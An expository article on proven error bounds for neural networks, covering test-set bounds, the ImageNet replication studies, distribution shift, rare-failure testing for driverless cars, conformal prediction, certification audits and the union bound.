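# Error bounds for neural networks, and why they trail guarantees of privacy, security and fairness

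## What an error guarantee for a neural network says

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. A computer program adjusts them until the function reproduces a set of examples, and the people who run the program hope that the function will do equally well on new examples. An error bound is a proven upper limit on how often a trained network will be wrong on new data. Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis published founding results of this kind in 1971, decades before anyone trained networks of today's size.

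### Training and testing

A neural network is made of artificial neurons. Each neuron multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the products, subtracts a constant (the bias) and passes the result through an activation function. The most common choice, the ReLU, turns negative values into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The neurons form layers, and the outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next. The weights and biases are the network's parameters.

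Suppose a fruit packer wants a network that sorts apples into bruised and sound. Its input is a grey picture of each apple, ten pixels by ten, or 100 numbers. *The mathematics of artificial intelligence*, Gitta Kutyniok's 2022 survey for the International Congress of Mathematicians, divides this kind of work into four steps. First, the packer's staff label 10,000 pictures and split them into 8,000 for training and 2,000 for testing. Second, they choose an architecture, here one hidden layer of 1,000 neurons, which has about 102,000 parameters. Third, they train the network. A program computes a loss, which measures how far the outputs are from the labels, and repeatedly adjusts the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers it, using a few randomly chosen pictures each time. Fourth, they test the network on the 2,000 pictures not used in training. In this example, the trained network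 mislabels 80 of the training pictures (1 per cent) and 60 of the test pictures (3 per cent).

### Risk, and what a sample can show about it

The packer cares about neither of those percentages as such. He cares about next week's apples. The risk of a network is its expected error on new data from a stated distribution, which for the sorter means the probability that it mislabels the next apple on the belt:

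R(f) = E[loss(f(X), Y)], with a loss of 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one.

Nobody can compute the risk, because nobody has a formula for the distribution of apples. The packer can compute an empirical risk, which is the average error on a given sample. His 1 per cent and 3 per cent are both empirical risks. The generalisation gap is the risk minus the empirical risk on the training data, and his best guess at it is two percentage points.

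To get from a guess to a bound he needs an assumption about where the pictures came from. The usual one is that they are i.i.d., independent draws from one unchanging distribution. Two pictures of the same apple break the independence. A new lamp over the belt, or a different variety in October, changes the distribution, and that is distribution shift. If the assumption holds, and the packer fixed the network before looking at the n test pictures, Hoeffding's inequality gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

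R(f) ≤ test error + √( ln(1/δ) / 2n ).

Here δ is the confidence parameter, the permitted probability that an unlucky sample makes the bound fail. With 2,000 test pictures and δ = 0.05, the extra term is 2.7 points, so the packer may claim a risk of at most 5.7 per cent. The 0.05 refers to the draw of the test pictures, not to the chance that a particular apple ends up in the wrong crate. If he repeated the test with fresh sets of pictures, at most one in twenty would produce a false bound. Tightening δ to one in a thousand raises the extra term only to 4.2 points.

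The same formula does not work on the training pictures, because training selected the network for doing well on them. A bound from training data has to hold at once for the whole hypothesis class, the set of all networks that training could have returned. The crudest way to get such a bound is to count the networks in the class. If the computer stores each parameter in 32 bits, there are 2 to the power of about 3.3 million of them. The corresponding inequality then limits the sorter's risk to 1,190 per cent, which is true but gives the packer no information, because risk can never exceed 100 per cent.

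A bound is vacuous if it is no better than what is known without any data. *Conjugate Learning Theory* (2026) defines the term more strictly, as a bound above the largest value the loss can take, and reports that the classical bounds are vacuous in this sense when a network has far more parameters than training examples. A bound that passes this test can still be useless. For example, a proven error rate of at most 60 per cent on a two-way choice is formally informative, but tossing a coin has an error rate of 50 per cent.

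### Three parts of the error

A network can be wrong because its architecture cannot represent the right function, because training missed the best parameters, or because the sample gave a misleading picture. Kutyniok's survey puts the three into one inequality:

R(f) ≤ [ R̂(f) − min R̂ ] + 2 · max |R − R̂| + min R

R̂ is the empirical risk on the training data, and the minima and maximum (strictly, infima and a supremum) range over every network the architecture allows. The bracket is the optimisation error, which arises when training fails to reach the minimum empirical risk. The middle term is the generalisation or statistical error, which arises because the training sample is finite. The last term is the approximation error, which remains even for the best network the architecture allows.

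Let g be the network with the lowest risk in the class. The risk of f exceeds its own training error by at most the largest discrepancy between R and R̂ anywhere in the class. The training error of f exceeds that of g by at most the optimisation error. The training error of g exceeds its risk by at most the same largest discrepancy, so the discrepancy counts twice in the bound.

For the apple sorter, only one of these is easy to see. Training error cannot fall below zero, so an observed 1 per cent means that optimisation added at most one percentage point. The packer cannot tell from the 3 per cent error on the test set whether 1,000 neurons or 8,000 pictures are too few, because a test measures the total error. *Error Analysis of Deep Learning*, a review of the field by Jiao, Wu and colleagues (2026), also subtracts the error of the best possible predictor, which is above zero here because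 some bruises do not show in any photograph.

This division has shaped the subject, and the textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) has a block of chapters for each term. But combining the results for each term does not automatically give a guarantee for a trained network. Jiao and colleagues write that analyses of a class of networks often assume that training found the exact minimum. The representative guarantees they give for all three parts together concern specially structured networks, made of many small subnetworks side by side and trained by a method that keeps the parameters inside a fixed region.

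The error can also shrink very slowly as data is added. For estimating a smooth function from n noisy observations, the classical analysis in the review gives an average squared error that shrinks like n to the power −2β/(2β+d), up to logarithmic factors, where d is the number of inputs and β measures smoothness. With the sorter's 100 pixels and β = 1, the exponent is −1/51, so halving the error takes 2⁵¹ times as much data, or about two quadrillion times. This is a worst case over all functions of that smoothness, and real photographs have much more structure than it assumes. Jiao and colleagues survey conditions that loosen the dependence on d. Still, the slow worst-case rate helps explain why so few of the field's correct theorems give usable percentages.

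### What the guarantee is about

Proofs about neural networks concern different objects, and it is easy to take a proof about one for a proof about another.

Some theorems guarantee that, for any distribution in some family, a training procedure returns a network with low risk with probability at least 1 − δ. The convergence rates above are of this type. Differential privacy is also a guarantee about a procedure. It limits how much one person's record can change the distribution of an algorithm's outputs, so inspecting the finished parameters alone cannot establish it.

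The packer's 5.7 per cent instead bounds the average error of one finished model. It limits how many apples per thousand the model will misjudge in the long run, but doesn't identify which ones. *A Theory for Worst-Case vs. Average-Case Guarantees for LLMs* (Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2025) starts from the fact that average accuracy gives no guarantee for any particular input.

*Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (Couteau, Melissaris and Paris, 2026) works out how many samples and model evaluations an outside auditor needs to check an average without trusting the model's owner. If a margin of g separates the claims the auditor should accept from those it should reject, then with the owner's help it still needs on the order of 1/g² fresh samples, but it has to evaluate the model on only about 1/g samples. For a margin of one percentage point, that is roughly 10,000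 pictures and 100 evaluations, leaving out constants. The paper also proves that every protocol needs on the order of 1/g² samples when the rates in question stay away from 0 and 100 per cent and the auditor cannot choose which samples it gets.

Formal verification proves properties of a model's output over a set of inputs. It might prove that the answer stays the same for every version of one apple's picture in which no pixel changes by more than 1 per cent. The proof covers every input in the set, so it involves no distribution and no δ. However, somebody has to write the property down. This is easy when the property is that the answer does not change, but specifying that the answer is right would require a formula for a bruise, and the packer needs the network because he has no such formula.

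Last, a proof can cover a single computation. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) describes a "proof of inference", which certifies that a given model returns a given output on a given input, and a "proof of learning", which certifies that a model came from certain data and training settings. With either proof, the output may still be wrong. A single answer can be proved correct only where an algorithm can check it. Amit and colleagues work on such cases. They train models to supply a proof along with each answer, and the checking algorithm is sound for every input, so it rejects wrong answers from any model.

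### Kutyniok's call for error bounds

*How Can Reliability of Artificial Intelligence Be Ensured?* (Kutyniok, 2025), an article in the April 2025 issue of the Harvard Data Science Review by a mathematician at LMU Munich, makes a clear case for why error guarantees matter. It begins with four problems. Robots and autonomous vehicles have accidents, which is a safety problem. Intruders can take over an AI system in a hospital, which is a security problem. Training consumes enormous amounts of data, which affects privacy. Most algorithms work as black boxes and often give biased decisions, which Kutyniok (2024) classes as a problem of responsibility in the lecture slides *Reliable AI*.

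Kutyniok attributes all four to a lack of mathematical understanding and argues that only such understanding can resolve them. She writes that it would allow "guarantees for success in terms of error bounds", as is customary in much of computer science and engineering. She also wants mathematical definitions of legal terms such as the "Right to Explanation", so that firms cannot interpret them to suit their business, and she warns that for some problems no training algorithm on digital hardware can guarantee a given accuracy.

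Error bounds address only part of the complaint. An error bound on the apple sorter would not keep an intruder out of the camera, or keep the pictures private if they were of patients. Nor would it show who bears the errors. A network that is wrong 3 per cent of the time may be wrong on 2 per cent of a group that makes up nine tenths of the cases and on 12 per cent of everyone else. Of the four problems, error bounds address safety most directly, but even there they cover only the average error. Kutyniok offers them as an example of what theory could deliver and treats explanation separately.

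The comparison with engineering also makes the prospects look somewhat better than they are. A numerical analyst who bounds the error of a simulation starts from written equations, but nobody has written down the distribution that the packer starts from.

### Szyller's ordering of guarantees

Sebastian Szyller, who works on the security and privacy of machine learning at Aalto University, approaches reliability from fields that already have strong proofs. In his talk *Pinky Promise or Ironclad?*, Szyller (2026) ranks guarantees by strength. Empirical guarantees ("we tested it") are the weakest, and he includes robustness and the weaker privacy techniques among them. Statistical guarantees, which hold with a stated probability, are in the middle. Formal guarantees, which provably hold, are the strongest, and his examples are cryptography and "never doing anything". Differential privacy and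 cryptography are his gold standards. He wants a guarantee to compose with others along a pipeline, have adjustable strength and a formal definition, and be possible to check.

Szyller mainly criticizes the habit of attacking one's own system and reporting that the attack failed. He grants that this catches bugs but argues that it gives no bound, because a future attacker may be better. *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025) likewise argues that a failed attempt to detect whether a record was in the training data does not show that the system is safe. In an earlier version of the talk, Szyller applies this to the EU AI Act, which requires high-risk systems to pass a conformity assessment. He argues that without formal guarantees, the assessment becomes a box-ticking exercise.

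But "we tested it" can mean two rather different things. A failed attack is a search that found nothing, and no inequality turns it into a limit on what a better search would find. For a test on randomly drawn pictures, an inequality does give a limit on the error, and the packer's 5.7 per cent came from it. Szyller's ordering reflects this difference, since he lists PAC learning in the statistical middle, right beside differential privacy. PAC learning, short for "probably approximately correct", is the theory to which error bounds belong. "Approximately" refers to the limit on the error and "probably" to 1 − δ.

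So an error bound and a differential privacy guarantee are the same sort of thing on his scale, but their probabilities come from different sources. Differential privacy gets its probability from random noise that the developer adds, while an error bound gets it from the draw of the data, which the developer can only hope was i.i.d.

### Whether error bounds lag

The evidence is mixed on whether error bounds trail the guarantees in neighbouring fields. In 2022 Kutyniok listed "missing error bounds" among the field's defects, but by 2025 wrote that researchers had achieved them in many settings, though often specialised ones.

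As evidence that error bounds lag behind other guarantees, *Bound to Disagree* (2026) reports that bounds based on the size of a network's weights are generally vacuous or impossible to compute for deep networks, and sometimes move in the opposite direction from the true error. *Position* (2025) argues that many of the quantities behind such bounds are fragile: small changes in training that barely affect performance can change them drastically. Such fragile quantities probably don't measure what makes a network accurate.

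By contrast, Göring, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Escaping Parameter Space*, bound the error of ordinary trained networks without modifying them. They train one network on all the data and five more with a fifth of the data held out each time. They also predict the held-out labels by a simple vote among similar training examples, judging similarity by the network's last hidden layer. They then measure how often the vote is wrong, how often it disagrees with the network, and how often the networks trained with and without the held-out fifth disagree. Upper limits on these three rates add up to an upper limit on the error of the network in use. At a total confidence parameter of 0.05, that limit is 2.6 per cent on MNIST (a standard set of handwritten digits), 12.4 per cent on CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) and 44.6 per cent on CIFAR-100 (a hundred classes).

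These bounds are far from vacuous, but they are looser than the bound from an ordinary test set. For networks trained from scratch on CIFAR-10, the smallest gap Göring and colleagues report between bound and measured error is 8.0 points, while Hoeffding's inequality with 10,000 labelled test images gives a gap of 1.2 points. The advantages of their method are that every labelled example can be used for training and that the three terms show where the error lies.

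Anyone with a few thousand fresh labelled examples can get a non-vacuous error bound for a network of any size, so the existence of such a bound cannot settle whether error bounds trail other guarantees. It would be evidence of a lag if error bounds regularly failed in use because the data had changed, while privacy or cryptographic proofs about comparable networks still held. It would also be evidence if tight bounds existed only for networks that nobody deploys, or if outsiders could check the other guarantees but had to take error rates on trust.

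The claim would be much weaker if the guarantees of privacy, security and fairness turned out to be equally narrow. A privacy guarantee has an adjustable setting, which a developer can make so loose that it protects very little. A fairness guarantee may cover one definition of fairness and leave out another that matters more to the people affected. Even a flawless proof that a computer ran the apple sorter correctly is no evidence of a lead over error bounds, because it doesn't answer the packer's question.

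## ImageNet and its second test set: what a held-out test guarantees

ImageNet is a collection of labelled photographs in a thousand classes, and for most of the 2010s it was the standard benchmark in image recognition. Networks train on about 1.2 million of its pictures. Most papers report accuracy on another 50,000, officially the validation set, so these serve as the test set. In 2019, researchers at Berkeley built a second test set using the same procedure, and every network they tried did much worse on it. ImageNet had offered unusually good conditions for a test-set bound, with a large sample, a documented procedure and a decade of public results.

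### Fifty thousand images and half a percentage point

Wassily Hoeffding's 1963 inequality applies to the average of n independent quantities that lie between 0 and 1 and share the same mean. The probability that the observed average falls short of the mean by t or more is at most e^(−2nt²). In a test, the quantity for each image is 1 if the network mislabels it and 0 if not, so the mean is the risk and the observed average is the test error. Setting e^(−2nt²) equal to the confidence parameter δ and solving for t gives √( ln(1/δ) / 2n ), the extra term in the apple packer's bound. With 50,000 images and δ = 0.05, this term is 0.55 percentage points.

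In the proof, Dᵢ is the risk minus the result on image i. For any positive s, the sum of the Dᵢ reaches nt exactly when e^(s·ΣDᵢ) reaches e^(snt). By Markov's inequality, the probability of this is at most the expected value of e^(s·ΣDᵢ) divided by e^(snt). Since the images are independent, that expected value is a product of n factors, one per image, and each factor is at most e^(s²/8) because Dᵢ varies over an interval of length 1. The probability is therefore at most e^(ns²/8 − snt), which is smallest at s = 4t, where it equals e^(−2nt²).

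This argument uses only whether the network labels each test image correctly, so the margin of error is the same half point for a network with a hundred parameters as for one with a billion. This is not true of bounds computed from training data. PNASNet, the most accurate network in the Berkeley study, mislabels 17.1 per cent of the 50,000 images, so its risk is at most 17.7 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence.

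This holds only if nobody chose the network with the help of the test images. If researchers fix k networks in advance and want a bound that holds for all of them at once, they divide δ by k, which raises the extra term to only 1.0 points for a thousand networks and 1.3 points for a million. But people using ImageNet tried a setting, looked at the score, changed the setting and looked again, so each new network depended on the test images through the scores of earlier ones. Nobody could have listed in advance all the networks this process might produce. Strictly speaking, the half-point bound does not cover most published results, and by 2019 many people suspected that the field had spent years fitting its methods to 50,000 particular photographs.

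### Building the second test set

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built a second test set to check whether classifiers did as well on new pictures. They knew of no spare pictures from the original collection, so they repeated the procedure that had produced it. They searched the photo-sharing site Flickr for images uploaded in about the same period as the originals. Then they paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to pick out the pictures that showed a given class from grids of 48. At least ten workers saw each picture, and the share who picked it is its selection frequency. The grids also included some original ImageNet pictures, so that old and new could be compared on the same scale. For each class, the team took ten new pictures whose selection frequencies matched the spread among the old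 ones, and removed wrong labels by hand. The resulting 10,000 images had an average selection frequency of 73 per cent, against 71 per cent for the originals.

By that measure the new pictures were, if anything, slightly easier. The networks still lost accuracy, 11 to 14 points in the paper's summary and 11.8 on average. The eight models that the paper lists individually lost between 10.3 and 12.5 points. Five of them give the picture:

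| Model | Accuracy on old set | Accuracy on new set | Drop in points | Rank, old and new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 | 1, 3 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 11.3 | 21, 21 |
| VGG-19 | 74.2% | 61.9% | 12.3 | 43, 44 |
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 | 64, 64 |
| Fisher vectors (an older method without a neural network) | 35.1% | 24.1% | 11.0 | 65, 65 |

So PNASNet, with an error bound of 17.7 per cent, misclassified 27.8 per cent of new pictures collected by the same procedure. The team also built a second test set for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and found that accuracy dropped by 3 to 15 percentage points. The best network's accuracy there fell from 98.4 to 95.5 per cent, which means its error rate nearly tripled, from 1.6 to 4.5 per cent.

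Recht and colleagues consider three explanations. The first is bad luck in drawing the new sample, which they dismiss because a 99.99 per cent confidence interval for 10,000 images extends at most two points either way. The second is that years of tuning had inflated the old scores. If so, later networks, which had benefited from more tuning, should have gained less on the new set than on the old. Instead, across all the models, each extra point on the old test set went with 1.11 points on the new one (95 per cent interval 1.07 to 1.19), and the ranking hardly changed. Recht and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison would not reveal tuning that inflated every score by the same amount. But it is hard to see why a method from before deep learning would have benefited as much from tuning as the winner of years of competition.

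The remaining explanation is that the two sets come from different distributions, and an experiment in the study supports it. The team built two further test sets from the same pool of Flickr images. One contained only pictures that at least 70 per cent of workers had picked, and average accuracy fell by only 3.2 points. The other contained the ten most-picked pictures of each class, and average accuracy rose by 2.1 points. All three new sets had correct labels and came from the same website, yet average accuracy varied by about 14 points across them. The gap between the best and worst convolutional networks in the study was about as large, excluding AlexNet and its close equivalents.

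### The reply by Engstrom and colleagues

A year later, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, found a flaw in the matching. Ten workers give only a rough estimate of how recognisable a picture is. Suppose a raw Flickr picture and an ImageNet picture both score 75 per cent. Most raw search results are poor, so the Flickr picture probably scored high by chance and its true frequency is lower. ImageNet's makers had already filtered their pictures for quality, so the ImageNet picture's true frequency is probably higher. Matching on these noisy scores therefore selects new pictures that are harder than the old ones they are matched to.

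A simple model in the paper illustrates the size of the effect. It treats the new set as a mixture of the intended distribution and the raw Flickr distribution, which is that of unfiltered search results. With n workers per picture, the raw share is (α + β)/(n + α + β), where α and β describe how the true frequencies vary among raw pictures. At the illustrative values α = β = 2, the raw share is 29 per cent with ten workers and still 9 per cent with forty.

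Engstrom and colleagues then showed each picture in both sets to forty workers. The new set had appeared to have the advantage, but its average selection frequency was now 80.7 per cent, compared with 85.2 per cent for the old set. When the team reweighted the new images to match the old ones on these better measurements, the accuracy drop fell from 11.7 points to 5.7. Some noise remains even with forty workers, and two statistical corrections for it reduced the drop further, to 4.6 and to 3.6 points (plus or minus 1.5). On the last estimate, the selection of images accounts for about 8 of the original 11.7 points.

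The size of the correction depends on a fitted model of the true frequencies, but the direction of the bias can be seen without that model in the data that Recht and colleagues collected. When Engstrom and colleagues repeated the matching with five workers' votes instead of ten, the drop grew from 12 points to 14.

The correction weakens one argument against overfitting. The slope between old and new accuracy falls to 1.01, give or take 0.09, so later networks no longer gain more on the new set than on the old. Overfitting would make them gain less on the new set, but they don't noticeably do so. Engstrom and colleagues cannot tell how much of the remaining 3.6 points comes from tuning and how much from some other difference between the sets.

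Some of the drop may also come from the labels, because many photographs show several things and ImageNet accepts only one answer. *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet* reports that even when a picture can have several correct labels, the networks lose 5 to 8 points on the new set, while two human labellers each lost less than one point.

Engstrom and colleagues explain why the new pictures are harder, but the networks still get them wrong, so the bound of 17.7 per cent does not hold for photographs in general. Hoeffding's inequality remains valid, because it applies only to the distribution behind the sample. The mistake was to assume that "Flickr pictures of a thousand things, checked by workers" describes one distribution. Careful people followed a written recipe, yet a detail as small as the number of workers per picture changed the error rate by far more than the half point that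 the inequality allows for chance.

### What theory says about a changed distribution

Shai Ben-David and colleagues published the best-known bound for this situation in 2010. Let h be a network from some class, and let R_old and R_new be its risks on the old and new distributions, or domains. Then

R_new(h) ≤ R_old(h) + D + λ.

The original test estimates R_old(h). For any two networks in the class, we can compare how often they disagree on old pictures with how often they disagree on new ones. D is the largest difference between these two rates for any pair, which the original paper writes as half of the HΔH-divergence. The last term, λ, is the smallest possible value of R_old + R_new for a single network in the class, so it is small only if one network could do well on both old and new pictures.

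The inequality can be proved by comparing h with g, the network that attains λ. On new pictures, h can be wrong only where g is wrong or where h and g disagree. The rate of disagreement on new pictures exceeds the rate on old pictures by at most D. On old pictures, h and g can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong. The risk of h on new pictures is therefore at most R_old(h) plus D plus the risks of g on old and new pictures, and those two risks sum to λ.

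An engineer can estimate D from new pictures without labels, because measuring how often two networks disagree doesn't require knowing which is right. Estimating λ requires labels from the new domain. Suppose the apple packer's largest customer tightens the definition of a bruise, so that a tenth of all apples change from sound to bruised. The pictures on the belt are the same as before, so D is zero. But on those apples any network must be wrong under either the old definition or the new one, so λ is at least ten percentage points. The sorter's error could rise from 3 per cent to 13 per cent, and the packer could not detect the rise from unlabelled pictures, however many he had.

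D is also a problem, because a large class of networks usually contains two that agree on every old picture in a finite sample but disagree on nearly every new one. The estimate of D then approaches 100 per cent, which makes the bound vacuous. Restricting the class helps, but it can raise λ, because there may be no network left that does well on both domains.

For PNASNet the measured risks differ by 10.7 points, so D + λ must be at least about that large. The bound allows a drop of this size but does not predict it. In practice, its main use is to show that some assumption about the new labels is unavoidable. Once the packer has labelled 2,000 pictures under the new definition, he no longer needs the theorem and can apply Hoeffding's inequality to those pictures, with the same 2.7-point margin as before.

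### Failures too rare to see

Errors are common on ImageNet, but some systems should fail only once in a million uses. Hoeffding's inequality works poorly for them because its extra term shrinks only with the square root of the number of test examples. Getting that term down to one in a million takes 1.5 trillion examples, even if a system passes every one.

Direct counting does much better. If a system fails at rate p, then n independent trials all succeed with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. A tester who has seen no failures can reject every p for which that probability is below δ, which leaves p ≤ 1 − δ^(1/n), or very nearly ln(1/δ)/n. At 95 per cent confidence, δ is 0.05 and ln(1/δ) is about 3.0, so the bound is about 3/n. Showing that the failure rate is at most one in a million therefore takes about three million trials without a failure. One failure raises the 3.0 to 4.7, and two raise it to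 6.3, so the same bound would then take about 4.7 million or 6.3 million trials.

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in the RAND Corporation report *Driving to Safety*, applied this to driverless cars, treating each mile as a trial. In 2013, there were 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven in the United States. Even with no deaths, driverless cars would have to drive 275 million miles to show at 95 per cent confidence that they do no worse. That would take a hundred cars, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour, about 12.5 years. Measuring a death rate of that size to within 20 per cent would require 8.8 billion miles, which would take the same fleet 400 years and involve about 96 deaths. Kalra and Paddock conclude that test-driving alone cannot establish safety before release. Aviation rules require even lower failure rates.

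The robotaxi company Waymo counts 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five American metropolitan areas up to June 2026, almost exactly the figure in the RAND report, but it drove them in commercial service. According to an Arizona news report, *Data*, a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car in September 2025, fell into the road and died after an oncoming car struck them. A fair comparison has to count this death, even though most people would not blame the software, because the human benchmark counts all deaths regardless of fault. Even if that were the only death in all those miles, the 95 per cent bound would be 1.75 per 100 million miles, which is above the human rate. To bring the bound down to the human rate, Waymo would need a total of about 435 million miles with no further death. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus*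 notes that the company still has too few miles to treat fatal crashes separately.

Statistical testing works well for injuries because they are frequent enough to count. Human drivers have 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so a few million miles are already informative. Waymo's own estimate is that it has 82 per cent fewer injury-causing crashes than its human benchmark. Clubic also cites a study by the American insurers' road safety institute, which found 81 per cent fewer injury crashes per mile over 50 million Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024.

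All these calculations assume that the trials resemble each other and the future. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a thread on a mailing list for safety engineers, Jones (2025) quotes Lorenzo Strigini as saying that the RAND argument assumes neither the system nor the way people use it changes. Waymo paused its motorway service in May 2026 to fix how its cars deal with construction sites. That was presumably a good decision, but a repaired car is a different system, so strictly the count of miles restarts at zero. To keep counting the old miles, an engineer has to argue that the update made nothing worse, which the 3/n formula can't show.

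### Conformal prediction

A test-set bound takes the network's answers as they are and limits how often they are wrong. Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed from the late 1990s, works the other way round. The user picks the error rate, and the method lets the length of the answer vary. Instead of "beagle", the output may be "beagle or basset hound". The simplest version, split conformal prediction, has four steps:

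1. Train the network, and make no further changes to it.
2. Take 1,000 labelled calibration examples that played no part in training. Give each a score that is high when the network does badly, such as 1 minus the probability that the network assigns to the correct label.
3. Sort the scores and take the 901st smallest as the threshold.
4. For a new image, output every label whose score does not exceed the threshold.

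If the threshold is 0.85, the answer contains every label that the network gives a probability of at least 15 per cent.

The number 901 comes from an argument about ranks. If the new example comes from the same distribution as the 1,000 calibration examples, its score is equally likely to have any of the 1,001 ranks when all the scores are ordered together, ignoring ties. The answer contains the correct label when that rank is among the lowest 901, which happens with probability 901/1,001, or just over 90 per cent. Using the 900th score would give just under 90 per cent. In general, with n calibration examples, the rank to use is n + 1 multiplied by the desired coverage, rounded up. The argument needs no assumption about the network, which may be large or badly trained, and its probabilities may be inaccurate. A bad network still gets 90 per cent coverage, but its answers are long and therefore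 less useful, such as a list of forty dog breeds.

The 90 per cent is an average over both possible calibration sets and inputs. Any particular calibration set of 1,000 will give somewhat more or less, with a standard deviation of about one percentage point, so a user who needs at least 90 per cent should aim a little higher. More importantly, averaging over inputs can hide poor results for a minority, such as one hospital's patients, just as an ordinary error rate can. The user can calibrate each known group separately, given enough examples from each, but the method cannot guarantee 90 per cent for every individual image without further assumptions.

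The argument about ranks no longer holds under distribution shift. Suppose an engineer calibrates on the old ImageNet pictures and uses the result on the new ones. The networks do worse there, so the scores of correct labels tend to be higher, and more than a tenth of them may lie above the threshold. If 18 per cent do, coverage is 82 per cent instead of the promised 90. The answers may get longer, because the network spreads its probability over more labels, but they may not get long enough. As with Hoeffding's inequality, the engineer needs labels from the new distribution to find out. Extensions exist for shifts whose form is known, for example when the engineer can work out how much more common each kind of picture has become. The ImageNet replication was not such a case, since another research group took a year to find out what had changed.

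### How TÜV Austria tests a system

Auditors already use these statistical methods for certification. TÜV Austria, a testing and certification company, has been developing an audit catalogue for machine learning since 2019 with the Institute for Machine Learning at Johannes Kepler University Linz. *Safe and Certifiable AI Systems* (Schweighofer, Brune and colleagues, 2025) describes the catalogue as of September 2025. It covers software security, ethics and data protection, but its core is what the paper calls functional trustworthiness: a definition of the domain in which the system will work, minimum performance requirements that depend on the risk, and a statistical test on independent samples from that domain.

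The domain definition describes how the data arise, the technical conditions for recording them, and how to draw a sample. An accuracy figure means rather little without the sampling rule. In an example from the paper, a network looks for scratches on painted metal parts, of which 80 per cent are blue and 20 per cent red. With a plain random sample, the network can reach 80 per cent accuracy by judging every blue part correctly and every red part wrongly. If the sample has equal numbers of each colour, the network must judge at least 60 per cent of the red parts correctly to reach the same accuracy.

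The developers first set the minimum accuracy, say 90 per cent. The auditors then calculate the probability of a result at least as good as the observed one if the true accuracy were only 90 per cent. With 94 correct answers out of 100, that probability is 11.7 per cent, so the system does not pass at the usual 5 per cent level. With 188 out of 200, also 94 per cent, it is 3.2 per cent, and the system passes. This binomial test uses the exact distribution of the number of correct answers. With Hoeffding's inequality, which applies to any quantity between 0 and 1, the auditors would need about 940 examples at the same observed accuracy to reach the same conclusion.

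Repeated attempts invalidate the calculation, as they did for ImageNet. Suppose a firm submits ten versions that all fall just short of the required standard, and each has a 5 per cent chance of passing. If the results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is about 40 per cent. Schweighofer and colleagues recommend stricter thresholds when several tests use the same data. The simplest correction is to divide the 5 per cent by the number of tests.

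The paper also lists mistakes auditors have found, many of which are forms of data leakage, where information about the test examples enters training. Some developers normalised or selected features using the whole dataset before splitting it. Some put frames from the same video in both the training and the test data. Others trained and tested a system only on data from German-speaking countries but planned to sell it throughout Europe, which is a domain mismatch rather than leakage. The paper does not say how often these mistakes occurred, so it can't be used to estimate how many published accuracy figures are wrong.

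The first version of a well-known 2017 paper on detecting pneumonia used 112,120 chest X-rays from 30,805 patients and split them at random. Many patients had X-rays in both the training and test sets, so the network could recognise the patient instead of the disease. When the researchers split the data by patient in a later version, performance fell. Hoeffding's inequality would have given a tight bound for the first version, but that bound would have been worthless as a guarantee for new patients.

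The scheme's weakest point is the domain definition, as the paper acknowledges. Nobody can write the definition fully in mathematics, so its meaning depends on how an "average informed user" would read it, a standard the paper takes from product liability law. That standard is sensible and probably the best anyone can do, but ImageNet's procedure was also public and in writing, and competent readers who followed it got error rates ten points higher. An auditor who wants the test to be repeatable should write down even details that look trivial, including how many people checked each label.

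### What Article 15 asks for

Article 15 of the EU AI Act, on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, requires high-risk systems to achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy and perform consistently throughout their life. Their instructions for use must declare the level of accuracy and the metrics used to measure it. The European Commission must also encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods. These duties are still being phased in, and in September 2025 Schweighofer and colleagues wrote that no detailed scheme for assessing conformity existed yet.

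The article specifies no error rate, sample size or confidence level, so its wording would let a firm declare 94 per cent accuracy after testing on 100 pictures or on 100,000. Szyller's worry about box-ticking has some force, but it concerns the law more than the mathematics. A regulator could ask for the sampling rule, the number of examples and the 95 per cent bound, and any competent auditor could supply them. The demand for consistent performance over a system's life is harder to meet. A test before release covers only the distribution on the day of sampling, so the provider has to keep collecting labelled examples from actual use and testing again.

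### The terms of a test-set bound

A held-out test bounds the average error of one fixed network at a stated confidence, as long as the examples are drawn independently from the conditions of use and nobody used them to choose the network. Most of the cost is for labels. Engstrom and colleagues paid 20 to 23 cents for each grid of pictures. At that rate, having forty workers review every picture in the new ImageNet set comes to 8,000 or 9,000 dollars before Amazon's fees. Anyone who can run the network and label fresh examples can check the result. Recht and colleagues could do so because the networks were public or could be trained from published code. Checking a private model requires at least the owner's permission to query it.

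## Networks that fit random labels: why bounds from network size fail

Testing a network on held-out data uses up labelled examples that could have gone into training. A bound computed from the training data alone avoids this, but it has to hold for the whole hypothesis class, and the larger the class, the larger the gap it must allow between error on the training data and error on new data. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues trained standard image networks on photographs with random labels. The networks learned the labels perfectly, so no bound based only on the size of the class can give a useful figure for them.

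### The union bound

One of these networks, a small version of the image-recognition architecture Inception, had 1,649,402 parameters and was trained on CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images.

For one network fixed in advance, Hoeffding's inequality limits the probability of a gap of t or more on n examples to e^(−2nt²). For a class of N networks, we need the probability that this happens to at least one of them. The probability that at least one of several events occurs is never more than the sum of their probabilities. This is the union bound, and here the sum is N·e^(−2nt²). Setting it equal to the confidence parameter δ and solving for t gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

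R(f) ≤ training error + √( (ln N + ln(1/δ)) / 2n )

for every network f in the class at once. It therefore holds for the one that training returns, however training chose it.

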